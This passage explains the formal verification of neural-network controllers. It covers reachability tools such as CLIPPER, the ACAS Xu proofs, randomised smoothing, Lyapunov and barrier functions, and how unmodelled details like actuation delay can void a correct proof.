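The shape used to enclose the possible states also matters. If the analysis encloses them in an upright square and the motion then turns them by 45 degrees, the next upright square needs sides 41% longer. After ten such turns the sides are 32 times as long, although the true set has not grown. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, think this is why their tool, CLIPPER, takes longer on turning vehicles than CORA, a rival tool that uses more flexible shapes.

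CLIPPER combines linear bounds with splitting. It can split the starting states, the range of a neuron's input or the set of states at a later time step. With a limit of 96 pieces, splitting later states as well as starting states made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting starting states alone. But the number of pieces can grow very quickly as the state includes more numbers. Dividing the range of each number into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces for a machine with four numbers in its state and a trillion for one with twelve.

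### From ACAS Xu to controllers in motion

In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified neural networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. The system had 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network took a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scored five possible instructions. The researchers' method, Reluplex, relied on each neuron being either off or exactly linear. It searched through the combinations of these states, skipping those it could rule out. It proved that the networks met some requirements for whole ranges of inputs, and it found inputs that violated others.

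ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), alongside much larger image classifiers. Such open-loop proofs cover a network's output at one moment. They don't show that two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft move, how quickly the pilots react and what the network outputs next. Several of the near collisions Lee and colleagues found involved these factors.

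Closed-loop proofs account for the machine's motion, but the systems they cover are still small. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of a verification competition. Sampling random starting states was enough to show that four of the requirements were false. The table lists the other eight.

| System | Numbers in the state | Hidden neurons | Time covered | Computing time |
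|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 50 steps (5 s) | 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 layers of 100 | 20 steps (20 s) | 0.7 s |
| Simplified car driving to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 50 steps (10 s) | 79 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 30 steps (3 s) | 3.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 30 steps (6 s) | 865 s |
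| Same robot, adversarial training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 30 steps (6 s) | 106 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 50 steps (5 s) | no proof |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 steps (40 s) | no proof |

None of the other five tools proved the last two requirements either. ANYmal's stronger policy, with its memory and 208 terrain readings, is far beyond this range. A twenty-second walk also takes about 1,000 steps.

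Training affects how easily a policy can be verified. Of the two obstacle-course controllers, the adversarially trained one took CLIPPER about an eighth as long to verify, and it took CORA 7 seconds instead of 265. This is probably because its network responds less sharply to small changes in the state, which keeps the bounds tighter.

Researchers have made the proofs much faster. CLIPPER finished the proof for the simplified car in 79 seconds, while an older tool took more than four and a half hours. But the proofs cover only a narrow range of starting conditions. The car, for example, has to start within a 5-centimetre square. The car is also the only one of the eight systems with an outside disturbance, which changes its acceleration by at most 0.0001 metres per second squared. The other proofs allow for uncertainty about where the machine starts, but not for pushes or sensor errors along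 the way.

### Smoothing, Lyapunov functions and barriers

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee without analysing the network. The engineer deliberately adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every observation, in testing and in use. Suppose the robot succeeds with probability p under this noise. An adversary then changes the observations before the noise is added, and B is the total size of its changes, the square root of their summed squares over the whole rollout. The robot still succeeds with probability at least

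Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/s).

The worst case is a half-space, as in the earlier calculation of the distance to the nearest failure. If 1,000 rollouts with the noise produce no failures, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The guaranteed success rate is then 96% for B = s, 77% for B = 2s and 40% for B = 3s.

This works for networks of any size, but B has to cover the entire rollout. If a single sensor is off by a constant amount for 1,000 steps, the total is almost 32 times that amount, so an error of only 0.032s uses up a budget of s. The guarantee is useful for brief errors but almost useless for a sensor with a large constant error. Zheng and colleagues also note that smoothing may reduce ordinary performance, since the robot has to act on noisier observations.

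Lyapunov and barrier functions can give guarantees for unlimited time. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and smaller after every step, so the machine must approach the target. If disturbances continue, engineers usually require this decrease only outside a small region around the target. For the robot on the path, the distance |x| is such a function. After one step, the new distance is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, which is less than |x| whenever the robot is more than 0.2 metres from the middle.

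A barrier function separates the safe states from the failures. It is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every failure, and if it is zero or negative at one step, it stays that way at the next. On the path, |x| − 1 meets these conditions, because a robot within 1 metre of the middle is always within 0.6 metres after the next step. The robot can therefore never get 2 metres from the middle, and proving this doesn't require calculating its position at each step.

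Finding a suitable function is the hard part for complicated machines. Researchers can train a second neural network to propose one, then use a verifier to check the conditions at every state in a chosen region. The number of pieces to check grows as it does in reachability analysis, and the guarantee holds only if the machine starts in a part of the region that it can't leave.

### What the proof leaves out

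Like the H-infinity guarantees for linear systems, all these proofs are about a model. CLIPPER's proofs treat each machine as moving in separate steps of 0.1 to 1 second, so they don't establish what the real machine does between steps. They also assume the controller knows the state exactly, but a real robot estimates it from sensors.

A correct proof may not apply to the real robot if the model omits a small detail. Suppose the robot on the path responds to its commands three steps late, and the model leaves this out. If the robot has been standing 1 metre from the middle, it keeps correcting for a position it has already left, and it swings further out each time. At the 26th step it is 2.09 metres from the middle and has failed, although nothing pushed it. The barrier proof is correct, but only for a robot without the delay.

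An engineer can look for omissions in the proof's model by attacking the certified controller in a more detailed simulator or on the real machine. The search should include delays, worn parts and sensor faults that the proof left out. If it finds a failure, the engineer knows what to add to the model before attempting another proof.
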